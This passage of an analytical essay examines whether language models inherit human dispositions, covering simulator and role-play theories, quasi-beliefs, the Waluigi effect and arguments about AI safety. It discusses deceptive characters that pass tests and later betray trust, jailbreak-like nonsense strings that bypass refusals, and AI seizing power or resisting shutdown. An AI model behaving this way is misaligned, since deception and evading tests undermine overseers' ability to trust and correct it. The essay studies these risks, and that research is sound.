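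Other observations count against a strong shoggoth view. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file. Outside conversations, post-trained models typically show no more sign of coherent goals than base models. This is weak evidence, since an agent with hidden goals would not necessarily pursue them in a data file.

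Marks and colleagues also have a more general reason to expect agency to come from characters. They think training tends to reuse mechanisms that a network already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals. A base model can already simulate people pursuing goals, and most post-training rewards conversation that a helpful, knowledgeable person could produce. But networks can also acquire agency without any characters. Reinforcement learning has trained networks from random weights to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without using any human games.

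### Mistakes that do not suit a character

Some chatbot behaviour is hard to imagine in a person. Models with advanced mathematical skills have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its reasoning but answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues attribute the wrong answer to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple yes–no questions about arithmetic, similar to the bias other researchers found in moral dilemmas. Certain near-nonsensical strings can also make chatbots comply with requests they normally refuse, although no sensible character would find them persuasive.

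They reply that a simulation can fail even when the network is simulating a character. A character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the author has the fact wrong. Likewise, a network that can't count the letters in a word can't write a character who counts them correctly. They compare Haiku's contradictory answers to the performance of an actor given conflicting stage directions, and the effect of the nonsense strings to getting an author drunk.

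These replies are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test. If human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour is only poor acting, very little could count against the theory. The explanation would be more useful if it predicted which oddities disappear as models improve. Mistakes caused by a lack of skill should become rarer. If a capable model kept a bias that suited no character, that would be harder for the theory to explain.

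### More reinforcement learning

The theory depends on post-training adding relatively little to what a base model has already learned. Marks and colleagues expect this to become less true as developers use more reinforcement learning, which would give networks more opportunity to develop agency outside any character. They are less sure whether training will keep reusing existing characters, particularly for tasks with no human counterpart, such as running many factories directly from sensor data. Their impression is that the theory did not become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. They find it plausible both that the theory will remain as useful and that it will become much less useful.

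*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory as roughly true of current models but argues that it won't hold for a superintelligence. The essay describes a model's reasoning as proposing several answers and choosing one. A kind character affects both steps. If a baby is between a kind robot and the coffee it wants, the robot is unlikely to think of kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it did. Reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics improves the search for answers, and may eventually lead the model to questions that no character in the training text faced. The network would then have to extrapolate the character's values, and the essay argues that it would do so differently from a person with time to learn and reflect.

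One reader replied that the traits developers reinforce along the way would mostly persist, so a model would not suddenly have to guess how a superintelligence behaves. The reader worried more that a character might have been insincere all along and would show it only once it had power. Another reader pointed out that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either.

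After far more reinforcement learning, an Assistant could stop resembling any of the characters in its training text, even though it developed from them. Similarly, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper come from the same ancestral limb, but neither looks much like it.

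## What "inheriting human dispositions" can mean

People wrote most of a language model's training text, so one might say that the model inherits human dispositions. This could mean at least five things. The model might reproduce the whole distribution of dispositions in a population, act like the average person, or have only the dispositions that nearly all people share. It might instead be able to act as any person the context calls for, or have the dispositions of one selected character. These claims are easy to confuse but lead to very different predictions.

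### A lost wallet and 100 runs

Suppose 80% of people always return a lost wallet and the other 20% always keep it. A language model manages lost property for a hotel. In each of 100 runs, it finds a wallet with cash and the owner's address inside, and it can post the wallet to the owner or keep the money. Each run is a new conversation at temperature 1.

| What the model inherits | Wallets returned in 100 runs |
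|---|---|
| The population's distribution | About 80 |
| The average person's behaviour | 100 if "average" means the most common behaviour, about 80 if it means the average tendency |
| What nearly all people share | Any number |
| The ability to act as anyone | Near 100 if the prompts describe scrupulous people, near 0 if they describe thieves |
| One selected character | 100 or 0, depending on the character |

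If the model reproduces the distribution, each run is like meeting a new person. The number of wallets returned in 100 runs then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4, so more than 95% of such 100-run tests would give a number between 72 and 88.

"The average person" is ambiguous. If it means someone who does the most common thing, which is to return the wallet, a model that copies this person returns all 100. It could also mean an imaginary person with the average of everyone's tendencies, who returns a wallet 80% of the time. A model that acts like this person would return about 80 wallets, as a crowd model would, but a second wallet in each run could distinguish the two. The crowd model would treat both wallets in a run alike, since everyone in this population is consistent, while the model of the imaginary person would do so in only 68% of runs (0.8² + 0.2²).

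A fifth of people keep wallets they find, so returning them isn't something nearly everyone does. A model that inherits only what nearly everyone shares could therefore return any number of wallets. But nearly everyone understands that the wallet belongs to somebody, and hardly anyone would burn it, so in almost every run the model should also understand that it has an owner and should not burn it.

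If the model can act as anyone, the number of returns depends on which characters the tester asks it to play. Fifty prompts describing a scrupulous night porter and fifty describing a pickpocket would produce about 50 returns, and a tester who used only the porter would report that the model is perfectly honest.

A model with one selected character returns all 100 wallets or none. If its developers had picked that character at random from the population, the model would have an 80% chance of returning all of them and a 20% chance of returning none. The average would be 80, but no such model would return exactly 80 wallets. In practice developers don't pick at random, so we can infer little from the 80% figure about the character they ended up with.

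### What the earlier results support

The best evidence that a model can reproduce a distribution comes from small networks trained on text by known authors. Andreas's network, for example, generated new encyclopedia articles that matched the three types of author in nearly the right proportions. Full-size base models do worse, as their low *SimBench* scores indicated. Even a perfect predictor would match the training text, not the population. A reader of *the void* (2025), an essay about chatbots' characters by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, pointed this out when another reader suggested an AI that would act as the expectation of a randomly selected person. So although 80% of people return wallets, we can't infer that a model will do so 80% of the time.

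Survey averages are the main evidence that a model acts like the average person. For example, ChatGPT's average ratings of social groups were close to people's. But a matching average doesn't show that a real person would give the model's answers, as in the earlier example of the town with 2,000 or 6,000 households. A match on one survey also doesn't show that the model behaves like people in other ways. On moral dilemmas, assistants favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

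Researchers have seldom tested whether models have the dispositions that nearly everyone shares, because questions that divide people are more interesting. The limited evidence is favourable, since post-training brought models closer to people on the *SimBench* questions where people largely agreed. This doesn't support conclusions about behaviour on which people differ. People also share some dispositions because they have bodies. Nearly everyone makes more mistakes after a night without sleep, but a model that writes convincingly about exhaustion needn't become less accurate after 20 hours of work.

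There is a lot of evidence that one model can write as many people, including the 275 roles used to find the Assistant axis. But the network that Joshi and colleagues trained couldn't extend a character to a new topic when the relevant traits were uncorrelated, and the character descriptions that Han and colleagues used changed questionnaire answers more than behavior. So we can't tell whether a model would return a lost wallet from its ability to write as a thief or from its description of itself as honest.

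In the coin-flip experiments, post-trained models favoured the outcomes that the Assistant preferred, which is some of the better evidence that post-training selects a character. If it does, testing the base model's crowd may not reveal how the Assistant will treat a wallet, and testing the Assistant may not reveal what the network will do when the context brings in a different character.

If most people are decent, we can infer that a model trained on their writing is decent if it copies the most common behaviour, or if nearly everyone shares the kind of decency in question. A model that reproduced the whole distribution of behaviour would keep about 200,000 wallets out of a million, which is too many to count as decent. For a model that plays a selected character, the inference also requires that the developers selected a decent one, and that makes the premise about most people unnecessary.

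### Simulators and role play

The number of wallets returned doesn't show whether the network or a character it simulates has the disposition to return them. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed distinguishing a simulator from the things it simulates, called simulacra. The network is the simulator, and Janus compares it to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the lack of knowledge to the student, even though the laws of physics governed every movement of the pen. Another student may pass under the same laws. Likewise, one network can answer a question wrongly as a conspiracy theorist and correctly as a careful professor, so it makes more sense to attribute the knowledge to the characters. Marks and colleagues make the same distinction, calling it "fraught" to attribute values to the network but "sensible" to attribute them to its characters.

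Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) build on Janus's distinction in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. Their simulator consists of a base model, the procedure that samples from it and a user interface. They argue that it has no beliefs or goals, even simulated ones, and that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". On their account, a user who gets a chatbot to issue threats has shown only that a network trained on all kinds of human behaviour can produce a threatening character, and has not uncovered the chatbot's true nature.

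They add that a chatbot is less like an actor, who studies a single part in advance, than like an improviser, who works out the character during the scene. They illustrate this with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. On their account, a chatbot told to think of an object doesn't choose one. It generates answers consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer rules out some of the objects it could still name.

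The test is to regenerate the chatbot's final response repeatedly. Suppose its answers so far fit only a violin and a cello, and it is equally likely to name either. It will name the violin in about half of the repetitions, while a person who had been thinking of a violin would name it every time. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web application that lets students play a shortened version of the game. The paper compares the chatbot's play to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version", where nobody agrees on an object beforehand and one emerges from the questions and answers.

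A mixture of authors produces the same distribution of texts whether one author is drawn at the start or the mixture never settles on one. The same thing happens in a guessing game where one player secretly picks an object at random and answers yes-or-no questions about it. Another player picks nothing, says "yes" with a probability equal to the share of the remaining objects for which "yes" is true, and finally names one of those left. Over many games, each possible sequence of answers and final object comes up equally often for both players. The two kinds of mixture can be told apart only if someone starts several continuations from the middle of a text, as developers do when they run copies of an agent from one saved conversation.

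Shanahan and colleagues concede in a footnote that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a monologue hidden from the user. Current reasoning models write this kind of text before they answer, so some of them may really have picked an object.

A more serious objection is that the argument concerns base models. Most of Nguyen's post-trained models favoured one side of a coin, which the laws of physics don't do, so some dispositions may belong to the network itself after post-training. The distinction between simulator and character can also matter less than it seems, since the hotel guest has lost the money either way. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once a chatbot can send emails or use other tools, it starts to look "a little moot" whether it acts for itself or only plays someone who does.

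### Quasi-beliefs

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to chatbots, leaving open whether they have real beliefs. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour, by an appropriate method, as that of a believer. Interpretivists, a school in the philosophy of mind, hold that this is all there is to belief. Other philosophers, such as Goldstein and Levinstein in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

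The best argument for quasi-beliefs is that they help us predict what a model will say. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and which still names the 2018 winner, France, as world champion. Without deciding whether the chatbot has a mind, we can say it quasi-believes that France is the champion, and so predict that it will also say the champions are European.

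Chalmers also asks which thing has the quasi-beliefs, and Congdon (2025) reviews the candidates in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. The trained model is a set of numbers, which do nothing until a machine runs them. A particular machine is also a poor candidate, because it handles many conversations at once and the provider can move a conversation to another machine. A "virtual instance" of the model, spread over several machines, survives such a move, but the provider can also switch models halfway through a conversation, and the interlocutor seems to continue. Chalmers settles on the thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the history of the conversation from the one before.

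On this view, 100 runs at the hotel involve 100 quasi-agents. If 80 of them return the wallet, there might be 80 honest quasi-agents and 20 dishonest ones, or 100 that each return a wallet 80% of the time. A second wallet in each thread would help us tell which, just as it distinguishes a crowd from an average tendency.

Congdon objects that quasi-beliefs are too easy to have. Chalmers grants them to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user. Congdon's stronger objection is that a prompt to act as a villain instantly inverts a chatbot's quasi-beliefs. He argues that attributing a belief to a chatbot isn't much use if one sentence can displace it. He also expects, though he hasn't tried it, that a conversation would stay coherent if two different models took turns writing its tokens, which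 would make it hard to say what unites a thread.

Chalmers needs only a consistent core of behaviour, and a prompt to play a villain may leave a large one. The villain still quasi-believes that Paris is in France, and needs accurate beliefs about wallets to steal them. The eight models that took the survey of basic beliefs kept most of their answers when told to be a dishonest accountant, although some of their moral positions changed. Congdon's objection is therefore weak for facts but strong for values, which we need to predict in the wallet case.

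### An unfinished character

The Assistant can have a disposition only if it is a definite enough character, and nostalgebraist doubts that it was one at first. According to a summary in the forum post *Jan's Shortform*, the argument starts with the original training text, which contained no helpful AI assistants of this kind. A network trained to predict one had to work from a brief description that left most of the character open. Understanding AI compares this to hiring an actor in mid-2022 to play a "helpful, honest, harmless" assistant without telling them whether to sound robotic or sarcastic. Developers filled in part of the role. In January 2023, for example, OpenAI began its standing instructions to the model by telling it that it was ChatGPT. Later training sets included people's writing about chatbots, which filled in more.

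Describing the Assistant as "honest" might determine that it returns a lost wallet, but not whether it deducts the cost of postage. Where neither the description nor the training examples determine what the Assistant does, it may have no settled disposition, and its behavior may just be whatever the network produces on a given run. In a reply to readers, nostalgebraist proposes writing the character so fully that people could predict its refusals from knowing what it is like, without having to guess how the network will interpret its name each time.

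One reader, posting as evhub, objected that post-training overwhelms whatever the original text suggested. In evhub's simplified example, a model has two possible personas, one good and one bad. Writing about dangerous AI might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits, but post-training applies orders of magnitude more pressure. Two bits multiply the odds by 4. If post-training supplied 20 bits in the other direction, it would multiply the odds in that direction by about a million.

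Another reader answered that many different characters could produce the same good behaviour during training. This strong reply follows from Bayes's rule. If two characters would give the training responses with equal probability, their relative odds don't change, however many examples the developers use. Examples of honest conduct can therefore rule out dishonest characters without determining how the model would act in situations the examples don't cover.

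A different objection is that people are unfinished too. Kind (2025) observes in *Humans Are Voids Too* that one person can speak as several characters, as when people improvise on stage or switch between ways of speaking. On this view, even speaking as yourself means speaking as a character you have chosen. If that rules out dispositions in chatbots, it should also rule them out in people. But a person's characters share needs, such as hunger, and usually memories, which limit how far they can diverge, while a chatbot starting a new conversation may have no needs or memories to limit it in this way.

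The Assistant may not be getting more definite, either. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist (2026) finds older chat models more uniform and generic than recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose personas seem less coherent. These are impressions, and measuring whether the newer models' choices, and not just their prose, vary more from run to run would make them easier to assess.

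### A technology with no character

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to look for an agent in them. Such technologies let people use information that many others have produced. A market price, for instance, summarises the decisions of thousands of buyers and sellers without being anyone's opinion. On this view, asking whether a language model is honest is like asking whether a library is honest, when it holds books by both honest and dishonest people.

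This view explains why one model can contradict itself so freely, since the books in a library often disagree. It also draws attention to who wrote the material and who decides what readers get, which is easy to forget when a chatbot says "I".

The cultural-technology view is compatible with dispositions, provided we don't take them as signs of a character. Unlike a library, the model at the hotel determines where the wallet goes, but bureaucracies act as well. A tax office may reliably reject late appeals, whoever is on duty, so it has a disposition in the if-then sense without having a temperament.

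It has more trouble explaining why some dispositions change together. In Nguyen's experiment, for example, training on bad advice also reversed the coin-flip bias. If a bureaucracy started giving bad advice about pensions, we wouldn't expect its predictions about coins to change. We would be less surprised to find several forms of ill will in a person who had turned malicious. A defender could reply that the training text links these forms of bad behaviour, so a technology that summarises the text would link them too. That is a fair reply, but we would still predict the model better by imagining a character than a library.

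### Stating the context with the disposition

We can attribute dispositions to a model as a whole, without choosing among its characters, if we state each disposition together with its context. For example, we can say that the base model praises fasting after a sermon and mocks it after a sceptics' forum. But dispositions stated this way are less useful for prediction. If we had to give the whole context every time, a complete list would be as large as the model's table of conditional probabilities. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ contexts of just ten tokens, most of them gibberish. Nobody could test them all, and we couldn't use the result for one context to predict what the model would do in another.

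To predict anything, we have to choose how to group contexts. Philosophers face a similar choice when they try to count the minds in a language model. *Where is the Mind?* describes the interpretivist approach of Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who look for entities whose behaviour we can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, while trying not to divide the system too finely.

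The same compromise works for wallets. Suppose a model returns 98% of them after ordinary prompts and 10% after prompts that tell it to act as a thief. If thief prompts make up 1% of its use, it returns 97.1% overall. That average is useful for predicting how many wallets the hotel will return in a year, but it is far too high for a guest whose wallet turns up after a thief prompt. Giving separate rates for ordinary and thief prompts covers both cases. A third rate, say for requests written in C++, would help only if the model behaved differently on those requests.

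The overall figure also depends on who writes the prompts. If thief prompts rose to 20% of the total, the model would return about 80% of wallets, the same as the human population. That match would be a coincidence, and it would disappear if the mix of prompts changed.

A description of a person also needs some context, because people have if-then profiles too. But it usually stays accurate when the person's instructions change. Someone who returned wallets when addressed as a porter and stole them when addressed as a pickpocket would be very strange, even though each behavior is familiar on its own. Actors behave like this on stage, but an actor who finds a real wallet in the dressing room will probably treat it the same way whichever part he is playing that night.

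## Every character or one human: the arguments about safety

A change of instructions usually doesn't affect a person's honesty, but it may affect a language model's. However, a dishonest person stays dishonest under any instructions, so which is safer to trust depends on the particular model and person, and on how much power we give them.

### Four candidates for one job

Suppose a bank needs someone to look after the accounts of 1,000 elderly customers. Whoever gets the job can read the customers' letters, pay their bills and move their money without supervision. The candidates are a base model, a post-trained model, a person picked at random from the population, and a person the bank picks after interviews, references and a trial period.

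| Candidate | Who looks after each account | How a thief could end up with the job |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A new character each time, depending on the context | The random draw or the context brings in a thief |
| Post-trained model | Nearly always the Assistant | The developers trained a bad character, or the context brings in another one |
| Random person | The same person every time | The bank was unlucky |
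| Chosen person | The same person every time | A thief did well in the interviews |

All four get the same powers, including the speed to handle every account at once. Otherwise, we would be comparing thousands of copies of a model with an ordinary employee, who works slowly among colleagues who might notice a theft. Much of that employee's safety comes from a lack of power rather than good character. We also have to assume that the prompts are good enough for the base model to do the work. With poor prompts, it might respond to a gas bill by writing an electricity bill.

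### Twenty thefts or a thousand

Assume that 2% of people steal from every account they can and the rest never steal. Assume also that 2% of the base model's characters are thieves, and that the model draws a new character for each account.

The expected number of thefts is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 in both cases. The random person has a 98% chance of robbing nobody and a 2% chance of robbing all 1,000 customers. The base model usually robs between 11 and 29 customers, and its chance of robbing none is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 600 million.

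If every theft costs the same and the bank can repay its customers, the two are equally bad on average. The base model might even be preferable, because an insurer would rather cover a steady loss of about 20 accounts than a small chance of losing them all. But harm doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of bad tasks. The table shows the probability of a disaster that requires at least a certain number of bad tasks.

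| Bad tasks needed for a disaster | One random person | A new character for each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 2% | 53% |
| 30 | 2% | 2% |
| 40 | 2% | 0.004% |

If one bad task is enough to cause a disaster, as it might be if each task involved a dangerous virus, the random person is much safer. The mixture is safer if the disaster requires many bad tasks together, as a coup would. Banks use this principle when they require two signatures on a large payment. If 2% of characters are thieves and each signature comes from a new draw, the probability that both signers are thieves is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If the same character signs twice, the probability is still 2%, so the second signature adds no protection.

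Post-training that gives every copy the same character brings back the random person's all-or-nothing risk, though the chance of a thief is not necessarily 2%. If the developers have a 0.1% chance of training a thief without noticing, the expected number of thefts falls from 20 to 1, but any thefts would still come in a batch of a thousand. Other banks may also be using the same Assistant, so one bad selection could lead to thefts from all their customers too, whereas banks that each hired a random person would get different people.

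A model that acts as a single character is easier to catch misbehaving, unless it hides what it does. If that character robs every account, an auditor will discover it by checking just one, and the bank can then shut down all the copies. If the model is a mixture of characters, an auditor who checks 50 accounts has a 64% chance of finding at least one theft, but finding one doesn't reveal which customers the next thief will rob.

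These figures treat the draws as independent. If all 1,000 prompts contained the same badly chosen phrase, it could make thieves more likely on every account, and the thefts would then come in clusters.

### What favours the model

Gradually emptying 1,000 accounts over a year requires a goal that lasts all year, and a base model that draws new characters has no such goal. Scott Alexander's *Janus' Simulators* recounts that early writers on AI safety spent the 2010s arguing about which of several imagined designs was safest, and that Janus thought language models fit none of them. Alexander agrees that a base model of early 2022 did not look like a goal-directed agent. Dearnaley (2024), in *Goodbye, Shoggoth*, compares a base model to a stage for animatronic characters and sees little danger in the stage itself.

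This protection depends on the tasks being short and separate. A mixture keeps the same character within a context, so a thief who appears at the start of a year-long task will probably still be there at the end. Even when tasks are separate, one character can leave notes that the next one reads, and a note about a plan to rob the customers is evidence that the character writing is a thief.

The second advantage is that developers can choose the character. Suppose a test rejects 90% of thieves and no honest candidates. If 2% of candidates are thieves, their share among those who pass is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.98), or about 0.2%. The bank could give its human candidates the same test, but developers can also put a model in the same tempting situation thousands of times, without its remembering earlier attempts, and correct it after each failure. However, if every thief behaves honestly during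 tests, they all pass and their share remains 2%.

The training text also contains much moral knowledge. Carlsmith (2025) points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a model must learn what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early in its training. He contrasts this with evolution, which couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. A model already has the concept of honesty when developers start to reward honest answers, so the concept is more likely to end up guiding its behaviour.

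Carlsmith acknowledges that understanding a concept doesn't guarantee caring about it. A successful swindler knows what honesty is and uses that knowledge to seem honest. Moral knowledge from many people therefore helps a well-meaning character act well in an unfamiliar situation, but it can also help a bad one avoid suspicion.

### Cruel authors and ordinary ones

The 2% in the bank example comes from an argument that circulates on AI-safety forums. One commenter estimates that 2–4% of people have narcissism, psychopathy or antisocial personality disorder, and infers that they wrote a few percent of the internet while mostly trying to hide their condition. The commenter worries about what will happen when a model becomes better than most people at detecting what these writers hide. The argument also counts fictional villains, who often behave like psychopaths.

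Nobody has measured this share of the text. The estimate combines several conditions and assumes that people who have them write as much as everyone else. Even if they do, someone with psychopathic traits may write an ordinary product review, so the share of text in which a bad character is recognisable could be well below 2%. It could also be above 2%, because ordinary novelists write about murderers, and historians and reporters describe real ones.

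The starting weight of bad characters matters less if a prompt can change it. Suppose they start with a weight of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and each villainous line in the context multiplies those odds by 9, as each endorsement did for the believers in the paranormal. Two lines raise their weight to 62%. If post-training cuts their starting weight to one in a million, six lines raise it to only 35%, but seven raise it to 83%. Making bad characters 20,000 times rarer therefore means that a prompt needs seven villainous lines, instead of two, to give them most of the weight.

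A carefully chosen bank manager doesn't become a thief after reading seven lines about thieves. This is the clearest way in which a person can be safer than a mixture. More villainous lines may not be enough, though, if post-training changes more than the starting weights. (Experiments on training errors have brought out bad characters as well.)

The second half of the forum argument counts against the human candidates. Most people aren't psychopaths, but they tend to be less law-abiding when they're certain nobody will find out, and they look after their friends and families first. The commenter cites how people treat farm animals and how autocrats treat their subjects as evidence of what an ordinary person might do with vastly more power than everyone else. If this is right, 2% is far too low for a random person with the powers in our comparison. The bank's interviews and references wouldn't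 help much, since they concern how the candidate behaved without those powers.

Dearnaley (2025) goes further in *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier*, arguing that because humans evolved to reproduce, they are at best allied with one another, with each side getting something out of the arrangement. An employer and an employee, for example, both act as if they cared about each other's interests until the employee resigns or the employer announces layoffs. He thinks the closest thing to real devotion is a grandmother's love, because she can no longer have children of her own. A superintelligent AI would need nothing from us, so if it cooperated as humans do, in exchange for something, it would have no reason to treat us well. On this account, a model learns greed, laziness and deceit even from text written by decent people.

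Dearnaley may be too pessimistic about people. Evolution may explain why parents love their children, but that doesn't mean parents love them in order to get something in return. He mentions contraception as a case where people want something that doesn't spread their genes, and such people could also want a stranger to do well for the stranger's own sake. His worry about power doesn't depend on evolution, however, because a person who is kind among equals may never have had the chance to be unkind.

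As a remedy, he proposes adding to pre-training perhaps a trillion tokens of machine-written text in which AI systems care only about people's welfare and want nothing for themselves. The humans in this text would be as self-interested as real ones, because a model trained on text about selfless humans would misunderstand the people it had to serve. Developers would then only have to make clear to the model that it is an AI. The plan relies on the model taking the descriptions of AI systems at face value.

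### The Waluigi effect

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) argues that extravagant praise for a character in a prompt could make a model's answers worse. On the internet, a character with an IQ of 9,000 who is perfectly honest and loves everybody is almost certainly fictional, and geniuses in bad fiction make stupid mistakes whenever the plot requires it. Adding that the description is completely true doesn't help, because the model may treat that sentence as part of the story too.

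Nardo's main claim is that training a model to have a desirable trait makes it easier to bring out the opposite one. The name comes from Waluigi, the unpleasant counterpart of the Nintendo hero Luigi. In Nardo's example, a prompt has Alice tell Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. A reader who found this exchange on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants and fears punishment for admitting it. A model trained on novels should also assign some probability to that. The prompt therefore evokes both a sincere Bob, the luigi, and a pretending Bob, the waluigi.

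Nardo offers several reasons to expect this. Rules tend to appear near violations of them, so a forum's ban on discussing pink elephants suggests that somebody there does. Stories often give a hero an opponent with the opposite traits, as *101 Dalmatians* sets Cruella de Vil against a couple who love dogs. Nardo also measures how much information a model needs to pick out a character X:

S(X) = −log₂ P(X)

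Here P(X) is the character's weight, and each extra bit of S halves it. Suppose picking out each of five traits takes 20 bits, and specifying whether the character has that trait or its opposite takes one more. The luigi then takes 105 bits. The waluigi would also take 105 bits from scratch, but once a prompt or training has specified the luigi, reversing all five traits takes at most 5 more.

*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023) objects that many characters have no single opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist, an atheist, a nihilist or a scientist, and a chatbot that always replies "plant" has no obvious opposite. The post also argues that the effect shouldn't occur for traits such as kindness, which a base model can already pick out with a few bits of information. If unkindness also takes only a few bits to specify, specifying kindness first can't reduce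 that number by much.

Nardo also conjectured that long conversations tend to end with the model playing the waluigi. The sincere Bob never praises croissants, but the pretender sometimes does, so one word of praise rules out the sincere Bob for good. Nothing the sincere Bob says can rule out the pretender. As evidence, Nardo cited conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile in early 2023 and never became friendly again. These came from a list of the chatbot's bad behaviour, which was unlikely to include conversations where it recovered.

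Readers soon found a mistake in the theoretical argument. Suppose a luigi always gives answer A, a waluigi gives A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of 0.5. After n answers of A in a row, the waluigi's weight is

P(waluigi) = 1 / (2ⁿ + 1)

Every A makes a later B less likely. Over an unlimited conversation, the chance that B ever appears is 50%, the same as the waluigi's weight at the start. So if the model remembers everything, half of the conversations never go bad.

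Another reader replied that a model can use only a limited context. If the context holds only the last ten answers, the waluigi's weight never falls below 1/1,025, and each new answer has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being B. If a waluigi keeps answering B after his first B, the conversation must eventually get stuck there, with a probability of about 99% within 10,000 answers. But if the context holds the last 30 answers, the chance of a B falls to about 1 in 2 billion per answer. Nardo accepted that the change isn't inevitable, since a model could also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

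Some readers added that stories also contain reformed villains and heroes who only pretend to be bad. Nardo answered that a hero who pretends to be bad is still a practised deceiver, which developers do not want in an assistant.

Nardo expects post-training based on people's ratings to keep both luigis and waluigis, and perhaps to make matters worse, because a waluigi who pretends well gets the same ratings as a luigi. To illustrate the first claim, one reader imagined a model equally likely to play Luigi, Waluigi or Bowser, an open villain. Training eliminates Bowser, so the chance of a bad character falls from two thirds to a half, but the only bad character left is a deceiver. Another reader objected that training would make deception worse only if it rewarded deceivers more than sincere characters, and that Nardo had not shown how it would. This objection weakens the claim that post-training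 increases the danger, but not the claim that it keeps both characters.

### The actress who stays sober

All of these arguments assume the danger comes from a character. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that assumption in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a particular bar. She might become very good at acting drunk, but she wouldn't get drunk. If she did, she would start to mix up the customers and predict them less accurately, so training that rewarded good predictions would keep her sober.

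They say the same of a network that learns to predict angry people. Humans can predict anger partly by letting themselves feel some of it, because human brains are alike. A network starts out with nothing in common with the people it predicts, so they don't expect it to use that shortcut. They think the output of a model trained only on humanity's kindest words would still be a performance, even if it moved users to tears.

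If they are right, the percentages in the bank example leave out the main danger. The 2% is the share of characters who are thieves, and it doesn't cover the actress who plays the characters, whom the bank has never interviewed.

The reasoning about drunkenness is convincing for a base model. A network that was permanently drunk or kind would be bad at predicting sober or cruel people, so training would penalise it. Post-training removes much of this penalty because it mainly rewards one character's lines. It would therefore do little to penalise a trait that spread from the Assistant to the whole network, and the coin-flip experiments suggest that at least one preference did spread.

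The comparison also implies that the network has motives of its own, as a real actress does offstage, but it may not. A network can predict drunks without being drunk, which shows only that it needn't share its characters' motives. Showing that it has its own would take a further argument. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between Simplicia and Doomimir, covers the same dispute. One forum reader suggested that suspecting hidden goals makes sense for a strange creature met in the wild, but less sense for a system trained to behave exactly as we observe. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that training checks only the behaviour, and that many different inner workings could produce it.

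Approval is a more realistic test case than drunkenness. Byrnes notes in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that nearly all people want others' approval, and that language models, which imitate people, behave to some extent as if they did too. Some people see this as a reason for hope, but pessimists reply that the behaviour is fake, or too brittle to last as models become more powerful. The two sides can disagree about what a model will do later even if they agree about everything it does now.

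### How human the motives have to be

Carlsmith wrote his essay partly as a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. He shares their suspicion that the motives of current models, if they have any, may be strange, but he doubts that strange motives have to be fatal. He thinks the most dangerous AI would be one that uses great power to pursue a long-term vision of the world. If that vision were even slightly wrong, the AI could produce a future that is worthless to us, and a human with flawed values might do the same. He therefore doesn't want anyone to build such an AI, and would prefer systems that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as deceive their users, resist shutdown or seize power.

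An AI can refuse to steal even if its reasons are peculiar. Carlsmith compares this to software that recognises cats in photographs. Such software can fail on images that would never fool a person, which shows that it doesn't see cats as we do, but it may still be reliable enough to use. By this standard, the bank needs to know only that the actress will leave its customers' money alone in every tempting situation that actually arises, whether or not she cares about the customers.

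That can still be demanding. If a system refuses 99.99% of the time and has 10,000 independent opportunities to steal, it has a 63% chance of stealing at least once. A bank may be able to tolerate one theft, but the first row of the table applies to an action that could cost people control of the future, so the system would have to refuse far more reliably.

Carlsmith also argues that anyone who treats a chatbot's threats as evidence that safety is hard should treat the many uneventful conversations as evidence that it is easier. In 2025 he knew of no especially worrying case in which a model had turned against people in pursuit of a truly alien goal. Most of the bad behaviour he had seen either served goals we can recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful, or came from models switching between recognisable characters.

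He grants that human-like motives would be better, because we can more easily predict how they will apply in new situations. An AI with some long-term aims might also find a harmful method that its rules don't cover. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on alien drives to keep a smarter-than-human AI from taking power, and wants any period when people must do so to be short.

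## Experiments that bring out good and bad characters

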